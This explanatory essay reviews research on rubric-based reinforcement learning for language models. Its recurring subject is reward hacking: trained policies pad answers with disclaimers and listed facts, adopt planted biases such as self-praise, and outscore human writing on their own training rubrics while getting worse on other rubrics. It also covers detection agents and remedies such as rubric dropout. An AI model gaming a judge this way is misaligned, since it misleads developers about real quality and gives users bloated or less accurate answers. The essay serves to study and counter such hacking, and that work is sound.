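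Within each of the four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's scores, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. The training judge's reward was highest at or near the end of every run, so it didn't indicate when to stop. In the weak judge's medical runs, across all three policy sizes, choosing a checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13 points on the panel's 100-point scale, while choosing by the training judge's reward lost between 0.45 and 1.81.

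However, the gap can't be used to detect a bad rubric, because it measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble answers written to satisfy the rubric. It will keep closing even if the rubric rewards the wrong things. In the strong judge's medical run, the gap was still closing at the last checkpoint, even though judges who couldn't see the rubric preferred the original model to that checkpoint.

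### When the rubric leaves things out

For that comparison, the three reference judges read the original and trained models' answers to 500 medical prompts. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Neither method produced a tie on 432 of the prompts, and on 304 of those the judges chose the trained model when they used the rubric and the original when they didn't.

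The judges without the rubric also rated each answer on several qualities from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model covered more but was worse in every other respect, and its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight. Half of the total weight went to specific statements, such as a fact about blood volume in pregnancy, and much of the rest went to lists, disclaimers and style. Criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%.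 By comparison, the condolence rubric gives 4 of its 14 points, or 29%, for avoiding clichés.

The rubrics put more weight on what an answer should contain than on faults it should avoid, because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer needs but can't list every way an answer might be wrong, bloated or beside the point. After training, the policy satisfied 42.5% of the more heavily weighted presence criteria, up from 27.6%. The biggest jump was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. It satisfied slightly fewer of the criteria about faults to avoid, down from 51.6% to 49.6%.

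Factual correctness scores dropped even though the proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed. As answers to a prompt satisfied more presence criteria during training, they tended to make more claims, including more incorrect ones. The judges' scale counted errors, with a score of 5 for one or two and 3 for three or four, so an answer three times as long would score lower even at the same error rate. Patients may still be worse off with the longer answers, because someone who reads three wrong claims among thirty can act on any of them.

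The judges without a rubric weren't neutral either. They had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those two descriptions roughly fit the answers of the trained model and the original model, respectively. Some counterweight was reasonable because judges often favour length, but the original model might have won by a smaller majority if the instructions had simply been to choose the better answer.

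The loss in quality was also larger when the training judge was weak. In medicine, the overall rating from one judge fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in science with the strong judge, where the rating fell least, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model it started from.

The disagreement was milder on HealthBench prompts. Judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 57% of prompts, excluding ties, and rated it only 0.24 points higher overall than the trained model. The researchers connect this with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to faults. But the trained model had learned from the other rubrics, and these judges saw no rubric, so HealthBench's weights can't have affected their ratings. A difference in the prompts is a more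 likely reason.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the reference panel may share blind spots with the training judges, and that they ran each configuration only once. They also haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. To test this, someone would have to train a model on rubrics that give more weight to faults and check whether its answers stay short and accurate.

### Planting a bias to see when the policy finds it

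In an ordinary training run, several biases act at once and nobody knows when the policy began to exploit any of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by planting a bias of their own. Their system, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

$$r_{\text{training}} = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

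A second judge sets *b* to 1 if the answer shows a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The main experiments used an α of 0.5. Because the two parts are separate, the researchers can see whether the policy gains from better answers or from the bonus.

They planted four preferences: for particular words, a particular format, blessings, and self-praise in the answer. They tested each on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, training Qwen3-4B every time. They counted hacking as starting at the step when both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers that had the preferred feature had passed set thresholds. The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking.

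| Task | Planted preference | Onset step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Medical | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Blessings | never | |
| Medical | Format | never | |

The odds ratio shows whether the feature was more common in good answers or bad ones. If 5% of successful answers and 9% of unsuccessful ones praise themselves, the ratio is (5/95)/(9/91), or 0.53. The clean reward favors good answers, so it discourages a feature that is rarer in them, and the policy takes longer to find the bonus. If the feature is about equally common in both, the bonus can take effect early.

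Six runs are too few to establish this as a rule. Rarity could also explain some of the delays, because GRPO can't reinforce a feature that no draft in a group shows. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that rarity is why two of the preferences went undiscovered. If the pattern holds for natural biases, a policy should find length and formatting among the first, since they often accompany good answers, and they would initially look like progress.

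After onset, most of the planted features spread quickly, but the preferred format did not. Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 barely altered how fast the format spread, so the limit seems to have been the policy's ability to produce the format, not the size of the reward.

Self-praise took the longest to appear but did the most damage. On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after learning to praise itself. Moonshot and Rubicon's developers had good reason to forbid self-praise. But on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers, the self-praising model from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5 and the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5, so a developer who relied on that benchmark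 alone would have picked the self-praising model.

The researchers also built an agent that searches training logs for the onset of hacking without seeing the two parts of the reward. In five of the six runs, the best version's estimate was within 16 steps of the reference onset. In the sixth, the run with the format bias, the estimate was 82 steps late, but the feature spread so gradually that the onset could be placed anywhere from step 301 to 443, depending on the threshold. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed the hacking in three runs. Natural biases are probably harder to spot than a planted preference for blessings. The researchers haven't yet tested the agent on several biases at once.

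### Scoring different criteria at each step

A policy can learn a shortcut for a criterion partly because meeting that criterion earns the same reward at every training step. Many rubrics also repeat general criteria such as "well-organized", so a policy that opens every answer with a tidy list can earn those points on every prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such shortcuts less reliable by leaving a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each step.

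The software has to score every draft for a prompt on the same criteria. For example, the plain and padded condolence notes score 12/14 and 10/14 on the full rubric. If the software drops the criterion about specific help for both notes, the plain note leads by 12/12 to 8/12, but if it drops the one about clichés, the padded note leads. Dropping a different criterion for each note would make the comparison meaningless. The plain note leads in three of the four cases where one criterion is missing, so training still favours it overall, but less steadily.

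The steadiness of the signal depends on how broad a draft's lead is. If the software drops each criterion with probability *f*, the lead over the group average has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k \delta_k \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion *k* and $\delta_k$ is the draft's verdict on it minus the group's average. Suppose two drafts are each 4 points ahead, one through a single criterion and the other by 1 point on each of four. With *f* at one half, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and only 1 for the second. The policy should therefore learn more slowly from an advantage that rests on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation for the method and not as an established explanation of their results.

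One drawback of the argument is that an honest advantage can also rest on a single criterion. In the bicarbonate example, dropout would often remove the criterion that separates the safe dose from the risky one. Yang and colleagues mention exempting essential criteria from dropout as a possible extension, but they haven't tried it.

The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to prompts from other datasets. Without dropout, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench-Hard, the most difficult part of HealthBench, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. The table gives Claude's average scores between steps 400 and 600, when hacking was well under way.

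| Test | Policy size | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HealthBench-Hard | 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The science results are more convincing than the medical ones. Most of these figures come from a single run, but the researchers ran the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout twice. The run in the table scored 26.2, three points better than no dropout, while the other scored 23.1, which is slightly worse. The difference between these two runs is as large as any medical gain in the table.

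Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Its peak without dropout was 67.5%, so a developer who could check with Claude and stop at that peak would have done much better than one who trained with dropout to step 600. Dropout is most useful to developers who don't know when to stop. It adds almost no computation, since the judge still grades the full rubric in one call.

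A variant called Block Dropout drops similarly worded criteria together. If two criteria state the same requirement, dropping each independently with probability one half removes the requirement only a quarter of the time, whereas dropping them as a pair removes it half the time. The paper reports gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout at every size. The 2.8-point gain comes from the medical model with repeated runs, and its earlier pair of runs shows a 1.1-point loss.

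Yang and colleagues also tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the drafts differ. It averaged 27.0% on HealthBench-Hard, below the 28.2% for ordinary training. They suggest that their method concentrates training on the criteria the policy is learning to game. If so, this would be a concern for any method that weights criteria by how well they separate drafts. But this was one run of a simplified version of the method, and the gap is small.

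If the rubric doesn't mention a fault, someone has to add the missing criterion. None of these changes can help, because a subset of an incomplete rubric is also incomplete.

### Accurate judges that train worse writers

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that a judge that agrees more often with known preferences can produce a worse policy than one that agrees less often.

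Their study, from October 2026, is about creative writing. They first trained Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of the story pairs that Fein and colleagues had collected from Reddit. This model, which they call Gold, agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs it hadn't seen. They used Gold's labels on story pairs to train smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges learned to write just "A" or "B", while thinking judges learned through GRPO to reason first. They then used each judge to train policies with an online form of DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories for a prompt and learns from the judge's choice between them.

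On fixed pairs of human-written stories, thinking judges agreed with Gold more often than non-thinking judges at every size. Fein and colleagues found instead that written reasoning lowered accuracy. The training method may explain the difference. When Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to imitate a larger model's reasoning, it reached 64.7%. When they used GRPO, which rewarded correct verdicts and did not constrain the reasoning, it reached 83.2%.

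In training, the ranking usually reversed. Gold rated the policies' stories on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Answer-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Their average lead across all eight was 126 points, or about a 67% win rate. One run with a thinking judge clearly over-optimized. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 with its own judge but fell from 803 to 501 with Gold. By Gold's ratings, the earlier version would beat the later one about 85% of the time.

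The less accurate of two versions of a single thinking judge also produced the better policy. The version saved after 250 steps of the judge's own training agreed with Gold on 79.2% of pairs, and the version saved after 300 steps agreed on 82.3%.

Accuracy on fixed pairs can mislead in this way because the judge learned from stories written by people but has to rank stories written by a policy that changes during training. Two judges with the same error rate can also make their errors on different pairs, and some errors change the policy more than others. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. It also can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the training method, because the two kinds of judge differed in both.

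Bigger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. Weakening the pull toward the starting model raised Gold's ratings over the range tested, so holding a policy too close to its starting point can do more harm than good.

All of these rankings depend on Gold, and no person judged any of the policies' stories. Gold is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may favor the same kinds of stories as the answer-only judges. Raychev and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-235B, compare the best stories from two of the eight settings, and it preferred the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons. Gold had put that side ahead by 135 and 269 points in those settings, which would predict about 60 wins, so the result is evidence against Gold's rankings, though Raychev and colleagues call it inconclusive.

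When the researchers checked the text for repetition, they found that in one of those two settings, 94% of the stories by the best answer-only policy began with the same line. Gold had rated this policy 135 points above its rival. Gold compares two stories for one prompt at a time, so it doesn't penalize a policy for reusing a good opening line across prompts.

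## Correcting rubrics with expert work

Rubric Dropout can't add criteria that are missing from a rubric. To find what is missing, a developer can collect pairs of answers where the better one is already known, look for pairs that the rubric ranks incorrectly, and revise the criteria until it ranks them correctly.

Suppose a hospice chaplain and a policy each write to the same widow. Both letters name her husband and avoid clichés. The chaplain's letter describes an afternoon with him but offers no help. The policy's letter offers to do her shopping on Tuesday and recounts three memories that are mostly about the letter writer. The chaplain's letter scores 12/14 on the condolence rubric and the policy's scores 14/14, though readers prefer the chaplain's. If the developer adds a 4-point criterion for keeping attention on the widow and her husband, the chaplain's letter scores 16/18 and the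 policy's 14/18.

Over many pairs, the aim is to make the average gap in score as large as possible:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(s(\text{better}_i) - s(\text{worse}_i)\big)$$

Here *s* is the score under the current rubric. A negative *G* means that the rubric favours the worse answers on average.

Many other criteria would also have fixed the chaplain's pair. If the chaplain happened to use a semicolon and the policy didn't, a criterion awarding 4 points for semicolons would have worked. Testing the new criterion on fresh pairs will usually expose such a coincidence, but not if chaplains generally use more semicolons than policies do.

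### Where the pairs come from

OpenRubrics, a method from 2025, builds rubrics from the kind of preference data that developers already collect for reward models. A language model reads a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, then writes criteria that would explain the choice. If a judge applying those criteria picks the rejected answer, the method discards them. Judge models trained on the remaining rubrics did better on standard tests than other reward models of similar size. But the filter keeps any rubric that leads the judge to the human choice, even if that choice was bad. If crowd workers picked a confident wrong answer, a criterion rewarding confidence would pass.

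Such rubrics can also go out of date, because the policy develops habits that nobody had seen when the criteria were written. OnlineRubrics, from October 2025, adds criteria during training. A language model compares the policy's current answers with those of a reference model and turns the differences that matter into new criteria. If the policy has begun to end every letter with a hope that the letter brings comfort, the comparison can reveal this. OnlineRubrics reported better results with this method than with fixed rubrics. But if the comparing model rates the closing line as a strength instead of a fault, it might add a criterion rewarding it.

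Developers can also choose pairs in which both answers are good and one is excellent. These pairs can supply the finer criteria that GRPO needs once every draft is acceptable. Training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, so scoring mistakes at the top of the scale do the most damage. A policy that needs this training rarely writes excellent answers, so they have to come from a stronger model or a person.

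RubricArmor, from October 2026, searches instead for poor answers that score full marks. The condolence rubric, for example, gives 14/14 to this letter: "Dear Anna, I was sorry to hear about Tom. I remember the forty pounds he owed me. I can take his tools off your hands on Saturday." It scores full marks because it names the dead man, shares a memory, offers specific help and avoids clichés. A search like this can find a flaw in the rubric before the policy learns to exploit it. Somebody still has to recognize that the answer is poor, and if a judge model makes that judgment, the search will miss poor answers that the judge also rates as good.

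### The missing-section test

All these methods need a person or model to judge which answer is better. In the Meta technical report *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) skip this step by assuming that published expert writing is better than what a model would write in its place. Any good paper or novel can then serve as the better answer in a pair, and a model can write the worse one. They call their method Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics (RL-XAR).

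They first checked whether existing judges share the assumption. They removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from a computer-science paper and asked a model to write the missing part. Without a length instruction, models wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals, which tended to raise their rubric scores, so the researchers asked for roughly the original length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and as judge. The judge saw the rest of the paper and compared the two versions of the section twice, with their order swapped. A version won only if the judge chose it both times.

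The judges preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the judge. When they used a rubric generated for each paper, they scored the model's section higher every time.

Those percentages match 33 and 44 of the 52 sections in the researchers' small test set, so they probably come from just 13 papers. The researchers had Meta's own model, Muse Spark 1.1, rate 400 papers for writing quality and kept the 13 with the highest ratings, so "expert" in this task means rated highly by a language model. The story and Wikipedia tasks described below have better evidence of expertise, since they use novels by prize-winning authors and articles that passed Wikipedia's quality review.

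A more serious gap is that no human reader compared the original sections with the replacements. The researchers assume that a good judge should prefer the original. That is plausible for a well-written paper, whose authors knew what they wanted to say and probably revised it many times. But good papers can also have weak conclusions, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been correct.

The 100% figure is less surprising given the instructions for writing the rubrics, which called for criteria naming "the concrete claims, methods, results, or prior-work themes" that the section must convey. A section that crams in the whole paper will score well on such a list. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same weakness in medical rubrics.

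### Rewriting the instructions

Li and colleagues don't edit each rubric by hand. They revise the instructions, or meta-prompt, from which a language model writes a new rubric for every paper. The rubric has four to six criteria whose weights add up to 1, and a judge scores the section from 0 to 10 on each. The final score is

$$s = \lambda \sum_j w_j s_j$$

where λ is a length penalty. It equals 1 for sections between 88% and 115% of the original's length and falls to zero once a section is a further 20 points outside that range.

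In each round, another model, the optimizer, reads the current instructions, the average scores of the human and model sections, and a list of training examples with the worst failures first. Each example includes the two total scores, the names and weights of the criteria, and the judge's one-line reason for each score. The optimizer then rewrites the instructions to widen the gap between the human and model scores "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". A limit of about 1,600 words forces it to merge criteria instead of just adding more. It never sees the sections themselves or anything from the papers set aside for validation.

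The first trial used 32 sections from eight papers for revision and 20 sections from five others for validation. Muse Spark wrote the rubrics and the competing sections and was also the judge. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was the optimizer. On the validation papers, the average gap between human and model rose from −4.2 to +2.76 over five rounds.

The revised instructions give the most weight to whether a section keeps to its own job. The table applies weights from the instructions' suggested ranges to two invented conclusions, one written by a paper's author and the other a model's conclusion that repeats the main results in detail.

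| Criterion | Weight | Author | Model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leaves out what belongs in other sections | 0.40 | 9 | 2 |
| Selects and connects the main points | 0.30 | 7 | 5 |
| Wastes no words | 0.20 | 8 | 6 |
| Is precise where this section needs it | 0.10 | 5 | 9 |
| **Weighted score** | | **7.8** | **4.4** |

The model gave a 2 on the first row because an explicit rule caps the score there at 2 for a conclusion that dumps results. The rule resembles the pitfalls and vetoes in other rubric systems, but here the optimizer identified the fault from failed comparisons, so nobody had to foresee it.

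About three-quarters of the total change in scores came from marking down the model's sections, whose average fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The average for the human sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0. Even after revision, the judge gave some of the best-rated papers only half marks. The revised rubrics mainly captured what Muse Spark does wrong, and much less of what the human authors did well.

Some of the new rules are also too strict to be general principles of good writing. They forbid abstracts from mentioning methods, though good abstracts often do. The abstract of *Aligning Autoresearch* itself mentions the use of simulated users in reinforcement learning, so it would probably lose marks.

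Still, the rubrics also worked with judges that hadn't helped produce them. GPT-5.6 and two Qwen judges used the same rubrics and favoured the human sections by 1.65 to 2.15 points. As optimizers, Kimi and Claude Opus 5 both found instructions that favoured the human sections, but Muse Spark struggled to.

### Training against the revised rubrics

RL-XAR then trains a policy on the new rubrics, collects the policy's improved writing, and revises the instructions again to find what is still wrong with that writing. The cycle is supposed to continue until revision reveals no gap. Li and colleagues compare this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images while another learns to tell them from real ones.

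For paper sections, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on about 2,240 examples from 561 papers, sampling 16 drafts per prompt. A much larger Qwen model judged the drafts during training, and GPT-5.6 judged the final tests. They made three sets of rubrics but trained on only the first two. The scores in the table are scaled so that the human originals get 10. A score above 10 means GPT-5.6 rated the model's sections higher than the originals.

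| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen, after one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen, after two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The second row clearly shows reward hacking. After one round of training, the policy outscored the human originals on the rubrics it was trained on, but its score on the second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0 and its score on the third didn't change. A developer with only the first set would have concluded that the model writes better than the experts.

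The second round repaired the damage, which is good evidence for repeating the cycle. But the second rubrics are a poor general test of expert writing, because eight of the ten models compared scored higher on them than the human originals did. Meta's researchers designed these rubrics to detect the faults of one policy at one stage of training, and the rubrics seem to have detected little else.

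The researchers rank each model by its lowest score across the three sets of rubrics, which puts their policy first at 9.6, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 9.4. That lead comes from the first set, which the policy trained on, and the two models tie on the third set, which it did not train on. A tie is still impressive for a 27-billion-parameter model, especially since the third set was aimed at its remaining faults. But the 9.6 comes from the policy's strongest checkpoint, so it may slightly overstate the policy's performance.

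The story task used out-of-copyright novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners. The policy read about 2,500 words of a novel and wrote the next 300. To stop it from reproducing the passage from memory, the researchers preferred each author's less-read books and dropped any example that a model could partly recite. Training on 2,290 examples raised Qwen's score from 2.8 to 8.2, while the best of the other models, Claude Opus 5, scored 6.8.

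This gain is much larger than the one for paper sections, but there was only one round of training, and the final test reused the training rubrics, with a different judge. In the paper experiment, the same kind of score reached 11.0 while the policy got worse on another set of rubrics. The story experiment had no second set, so part of the 8.2 may not reflect better stories. The researchers also tried training the rubric generator and the policy at the same time, which gave a score of 6.0.

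The method did badly on Wikipedia articles. Qwen's score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 8.2. Li and colleagues partly attribute this to the judge used in training. With one set of Wikipedia rubrics, the gap between human sections and Muse Spark's was 1.10 points in that judge's scores and 2.64 in GPT-5.6's. But the training judge's gap was also about half of GPT-5.6's with the corresponding story rubrics (2.22 versus 4.52), and the story training worked.

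Missing knowledge is another likely cause. The policy can use the rest of the paper when it writes a paper section, but for a Wikipedia section it gets only a title, a heading and possibly the preceding text, so it has to supply the facts from memory. A small model has learned fewer facts about an obscure subject than GPT-5.6, and a rubric about selection and economy can't supply them. If missing knowledge is the cause, the method should also be less useful for medical advice than for letters, unless the policy can look things up.

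### Thirty-eight human comparisons

On September 29, 2026, a month before the technical report came out, Jason Weston, one of its senior authors, announced on X that "we've solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news article about the work, pointed out that the claim rested on 38 human judgements.

The researchers made those judgements themselves. In 18 comparisons, they read two versions of a section from one of their own papers without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained Qwen to the untrained one 16 times. In 20 comparisons of story continuations, they preferred the trained model 19 times. They found that the untrained model turned sections into miniature papers with too many details, and that its stories strayed from the author's style and used poor similes, such as air that "hung over the table like a warm cloth".

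Luck doesn't explain these results. If the judges had no preference, a score of at least 16 out of 18 would turn up about once in 1,500 attempts, and at least 19 out of 20 about once in 50,000. Researchers are also well placed to judge a section of their own paper. But these judges had built the method and knew that the training discouraged miniature papers, so they could often have guessed which version came from it. Asking ten outside researchers to judge sections from their own papers would have taken little effort and made the result far more convincing.

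The choice of opponent limits the result more than the number of judges does. Beating an untrained model shows that training helped, but only scores from Meta's own rubrics suggest that readers would prefer the trained model to Claude or GPT-5.6, or rate it close to the human originals. The results also include no Qwen model trained the same way on ordinary rubrics, so any training that held sections to the right length and rewarded a judge's idea of good prose might have produced some of the improvement.

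The technical report makes more modest claims than the announcement. In it, Li and colleagues call the human comparisons small and preliminary, and concede that the rubrics may be biased toward their model and don't fully capture expert quality. At Thanksgiving, the newsletter *AI #196* still described AI systems as "remarkably bad" at writing, although it wasn't discussing this method.

### One writer and a panel of critics

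The Meta tests don't show whether people prefer the human text that judge models reject. The essay *On Slop* has some evidence from one person. Its author, who drafts blog posts with Claude, gave a model a list of the points in one of his paragraphs, had it write five versions, and asked a model grader to pick the best. The winner was worse than his original paragraph.

He then ranked human-written and model-rewritten texts without knowing which was which. He ranked the human text higher in 90% of cases, while the model grader did so in 5%. He guesses that the grader learned from the same kind of prose it was supposed to filter out, and so scores that style as good writing.

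Reversing such a grader's verdicts would not reliably pick the best of five drafts by the same model, because the draft it likes least could be the plainest or could just be broken. Reversal would work for choosing between a human text and a model's, but nobody needs a grader for that. The author also points out that picking the worst of several drafts is the mirror image of picking the best only if quality is distributed symmetrically.

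*On Slop* argues that "slop" covers both bad thinking, which is much older than language models, and a recognizable AI style. It describes a grader with a separate part for each. A program measures the style by counting words and patterns from a fixed list. A panel of critics checks the thinking, and each critic is a strong model with a strict rubric for one class of defect and instructions to report nothing else. Another model revised a paragraph repeatedly against both parts. After about six rounds, the style count was usually near zero, and the critics still reported faults, but almost none were critical.

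Having a critic look only for contradictions prevents polish from outweighing them, as it can when a judge gives one overall verdict.

In a blind test on 40 new paragraphs, the author clearly preferred the revised text to a single rewrite by a frontier model, and chose it over the human original about half the time. He says he recognized some of the originals and finds the revised prose a bit flat. With only 40 paragraphs, his true rate of preferring the revised text to the original could plausibly be between about 35% and 65%. He was also the only reader, and he had chosen the faults to look for before judging whether removing them helped.

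The month's experiments cost him about $300. That is affordable for a blog, but using several strong critics on every draft in a training run would cost far more. The author also points out that the word counter would be easy to game if a model optimized hard against it. He was revising only a few paragraphs, so the model had little chance to game it.

### Quality or the marks of human authorship

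Li and colleagues' objective rewards any criterion that scores the human text above the model's. That criterion could be good judgement about what to leave out, but it could also be the number of semicolons, if the human writers use more of them. Rewarding a criterion like semicolon count would teach the policy to pass for a person without writing any better. The reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on professional edits may have had this problem.

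Several features of RL-XAR guard against this. The optimizer has instructions to avoid superficial tells, and it can't search the texts for them because it receives only scores and the judge's brief reasons. The criteria are also in plain English, so anyone can check them. For example, "Leave out what belongs in other sections" is advice a good editor might give, not a way to detect AI text.

Li and colleagues also tested directly whether the rubrics track quality, by sorting human papers into three levels of writing quality. The best papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, the middle group by 0.95 and the weakest by 0.37. Since people wrote all of these papers, human authorship alone can't explain the differences between the groups. This is their best evidence, but the quality ratings apparently came from Muse Spark, so it shows that two sets of model judgements agree. Even the papers rated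 weakest outscored GPT-5.6, so either GPT-5.6 writes worse sections than weak human authors do, or part of the score reflects something that human papers share regardless of quality.

The stories give more cause for concern. The researchers measured twelve surface features of the text, four of which appear here.

| Feature | Human | Untrained | Trained on rubrics | With added code reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
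| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Dashes per 100 words | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The trained policy doubled the length of its sentences and used almost ten times as many semicolons, well beyond what the novelists did. The result reads like a caricature of old literary prose. Some of this change is legitimate, because the task was to continue an early twentieth-century novel in its own style, but the judge doesn't seem to have penalized the policy for overshooting.

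The last column shows the researchers' remedy, which multiplies the rubric score by a measure of resemblance to the human passage:

$$r = r_{\text{rubric}} \times \frac{1}{12}\sum_{f=1}^{12} s_f$$

Each $s_f$ is 1 if feature *f* is within one standard deviation of its value in the human passage, and falls steadily to a minimum at four standard deviations. This part of the reward measures marks of authorship, and shuffling the words within each sentence would leave most of the twelve features unchanged. This reward term brought the sentences back to a normal length, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. The judge gave the same score to sentences of 27 words and of 20, which suggests that it was insensitive to a difference many readers would notice at once.

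Human authorship isn't a reliable sign of quality. Shaib and colleagues defined slop partly to help explain why people sometimes mistake human writing for AI text, which would be unlikely if only AI text had these faults. A condolence letter copied from an etiquette book has a human author but may be as empty as one written by a chatbot.

A better test would use pairs in which blind readers preferred the AI text. A rubric that measures quality should rank the AI text higher in those pairs, while one that has learned the marks of authorship would still favour the human text. Meta's method can't learn from such pairs because it always counts the human text as better. That does little harm while the human text is nearly always better, as in *On Slop* when its author preferred it 90% of the time. By the end of his experiment, he chose the human original only about half the time. If a policy got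 that far, half the training pairs would be in the wrong order, and a rubric optimized to separate the two texts would have little to use except marks of authorship such as semicolons.

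## Whether the scores track what trainers want

Meta's 38 human comparisons are weak evidence that its rubrics reward what readers want. A developer who wants better evidence has to check separately whether the scores match human graders' verdicts, whether the graders want what the eventual readers want, and whether both matches hold once a policy has trained on the scores.

Small mismatches between the choices of judge models, graders and readers compound. Suppose a judge model picks the same condolence letter as the paid graders on 80% of pairs, and the graders pick the same letter as bereaved readers on 70%. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, the judge agrees with the bereaved readers on only 62% of pairs. All three agree on 56%, and the judge and the readers both disagree with the graders on the other 6%.

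### Changing one thing at a time

A judge can also agree with graders without assessing what they assessed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tried to predict the preferred answer in public test sets from surface features alone, such as length and punctuation. Their predictions matched 67.4% of the votes on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human votes. On RewardBench, which controls for length, picking the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. Matching two-thirds of MT-Bench's votes therefore doesn't show whether a judge is assessing the content of the answers or relying on little more than surface features.

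Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Chen and colleagues turn this into two numbers for a judge:

$$S = P(\text{verdict stays the same} \mid \text{harmless edit})$$

$$R = P(\text{verdict changes} \mid \text{meaningful edit})$$

For the criterion "Shares a memory", swapping two sentences in a condolence letter is a harmless edit, so the verdict should stay the same. Replacing "he always saved me the window seat" with "he was always so thoughtful" removes the memory, so the verdict should change. A judge that passes every letter has an *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0, while one that reverses its verdict after any edit has the reverse. Both judges average 0.5 and are useless, so a developer needs to see the two numbers separately.

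In the experiment, seven judges graded original and edited scientific claims on whether each went further than its evidence. Some edits widened a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more forceful, for example by deleting "may". Three people labelled the edits without knowing which sentence was the original, and the researchers kept the 246 that a majority agreed had strengthened the claim. They also kept 96 harmless edits to format, wording or order, and set each judge's cut-off so that at least 90% of these did not change its verdict.

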